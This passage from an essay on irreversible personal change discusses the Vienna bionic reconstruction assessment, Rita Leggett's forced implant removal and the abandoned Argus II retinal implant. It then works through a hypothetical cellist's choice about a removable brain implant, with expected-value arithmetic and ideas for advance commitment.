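*The Vienna psychosocial assessment procedure for bionic reconstruction* (Hruby, Pittermann and colleagues, 2018) describes the other checks. A patient reaches the psychological assessment only after completing the earlier stages of treatment. A psychologist then interviews him for 90 to 120 minutes and scores 30 possible problems, including whether he understands that the amputation is irreversible and won't cure his pain. He counts as well informed if he has trained with a hybrid hand, but not if he has only watched "some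 cool videos on Youtube". The surgeon who would operate takes no part in the assessment or in deciding whether the patient is ready.

Seven patients completed questionnaires before and after. Their average mental health score rose from 43.2 to 54.8, and their average pain rating fell from 7.8 to 5.6. The results are encouraging, but there was no comparison group and the follow-up lasted at most 17 months.

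Ana could borrow parts of this procedure. She could practise with an artificial hand on a splint over her own to learn about its grip and speed, though not how it feels to have no other hand underneath. She could also insist that someone other than the advisor that recommended the change judge whether she is ready. But she would probably fail the assessment. Hruby and colleagues treat remaining emotional attachment to the old hand as a sign that a patient does not yet qualify. Ana is fond of her hand, which works well, whereas the Vienna patients gave up a hand that had been useless to them for years.

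There is no equally good trial for the brain implant unless someone develops a version that doctors can turn off. Without one, the musician could still proceed in stages, either by first trying a drug that has a weaker effect and wears off, or by waiting to get the implant until several other musicians have lived with it for some years.

### When somebody else decides

Whether a removable implant is safer than a permanent one depends a good deal on who controls the removal. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, received an experimental brain implant in 2010 that warned her when a seizure was likely. It gave her confidence she had never had, and she came to regard it as part of herself. Then the company behind it, NeuroVista, ran out of money. She and her husband tried to buy the device and were ready to remortgage their house, but surgeons removed it against her wishes.

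Reversal harmed Leggett, and by then she could not simply go back to her old life. The ability to undo a change is valuable to whoever holds it, and in her case that was in effect the company. Everyone with a Neuralink implant is in a trial, so they face the practical question of what happens to the device when the trial ends.

Users of the Argus II, a retinal implant that gave blind people a crude form of artificial vision, had the opposite problem. About 350 people had received one when its maker, Second Sight, gave up the product and came close to bankruptcy. Their implants stayed in, but they could no longer count on the company for repairs, replacement parts or improvements. When an implant failed, its owner could leave it in the eye or have more surgery to remove it.

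Even a successful procedure may depend on very few people. *Bionic Upper Limb Reconstruction*, a later series of cases, reports that the Vienna team's centre was the only one in the world offering the operation. An advisor that predicts Ana's next thirty years therefore also has to predict what will happen to the company responsible for her implant, and a record of good medical forecasts is no evidence that it can do so. She should ask who would own the implant, who would pay for repairs, whether another firm could legally and technically maintain it, and whether anyone could ever make her give it up.

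### Removable but still irreversible

Suppose Ana did control the removal, and surgeons could completely restore her old mind. Removing the implant would cost her 30, for the second operation and the wasted time. If she had it removed whenever it turned out badly, having it now would be worth:

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 30 = 48

This is well above the 20 that a permanent implant is worth. But the calculation assumes that she would have the implant removed if the outcome were bad. If it is bad because she no longer cares about things that matter to her now, she may be content and refuse removal. If she always refused, the removable implant would also be worth 20. If she agreed in only a quarter of the bad cases, it would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.1 × 30 − 0.3 × 100 = 27. So a change that surgeons could undo can destroy as much option value as one they couldn't, if the changed person won't want the old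 state back.

Ana might try to prevent this by committing in advance. She could write down now what would count as a bad result, such as not having touched the cello for a year or having lost contact with the quartet, and agree to a review after twelve months with her doctor and two old friends. She could also set aside money for the removal and make sure a surgeon would be available. At the review, she would at least consider removal with her earlier reasons in front of her.

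A commitment to *removal* is much harder to enforce. Pyotr, the young socialist in Parfit's story, could bind his older self because his wife only had to refuse to cancel a document. To carry out Ana's instructions, a surgeon would have to operate on a competent adult who was telling him to stop. No decent surgeon would do it, and most countries' laws would treat it as assault. Her later self might also object that nobody asked her to agree, and on Pettigrew's view her wishes count too.

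The better arrangement would be one that takes effect unless somebody acts. An implant could switch itself off after six months and stay off for several weeks, after which a doctor could turn it back on only if Ana asked. Nobody would have to force anything on her, and if her interest in music came back, she would be choosing with her old values and a memory of the new ones. But she would have to accept the automatic switch-off before the operation, and the maker would have to build it so that she couldn't easily cancel it later. It would also work only if switching off the device restored her old interests. If her brain had adapted and the quartet had found another cellist during those six months, some of what she had given up might be gone even with the implant off.
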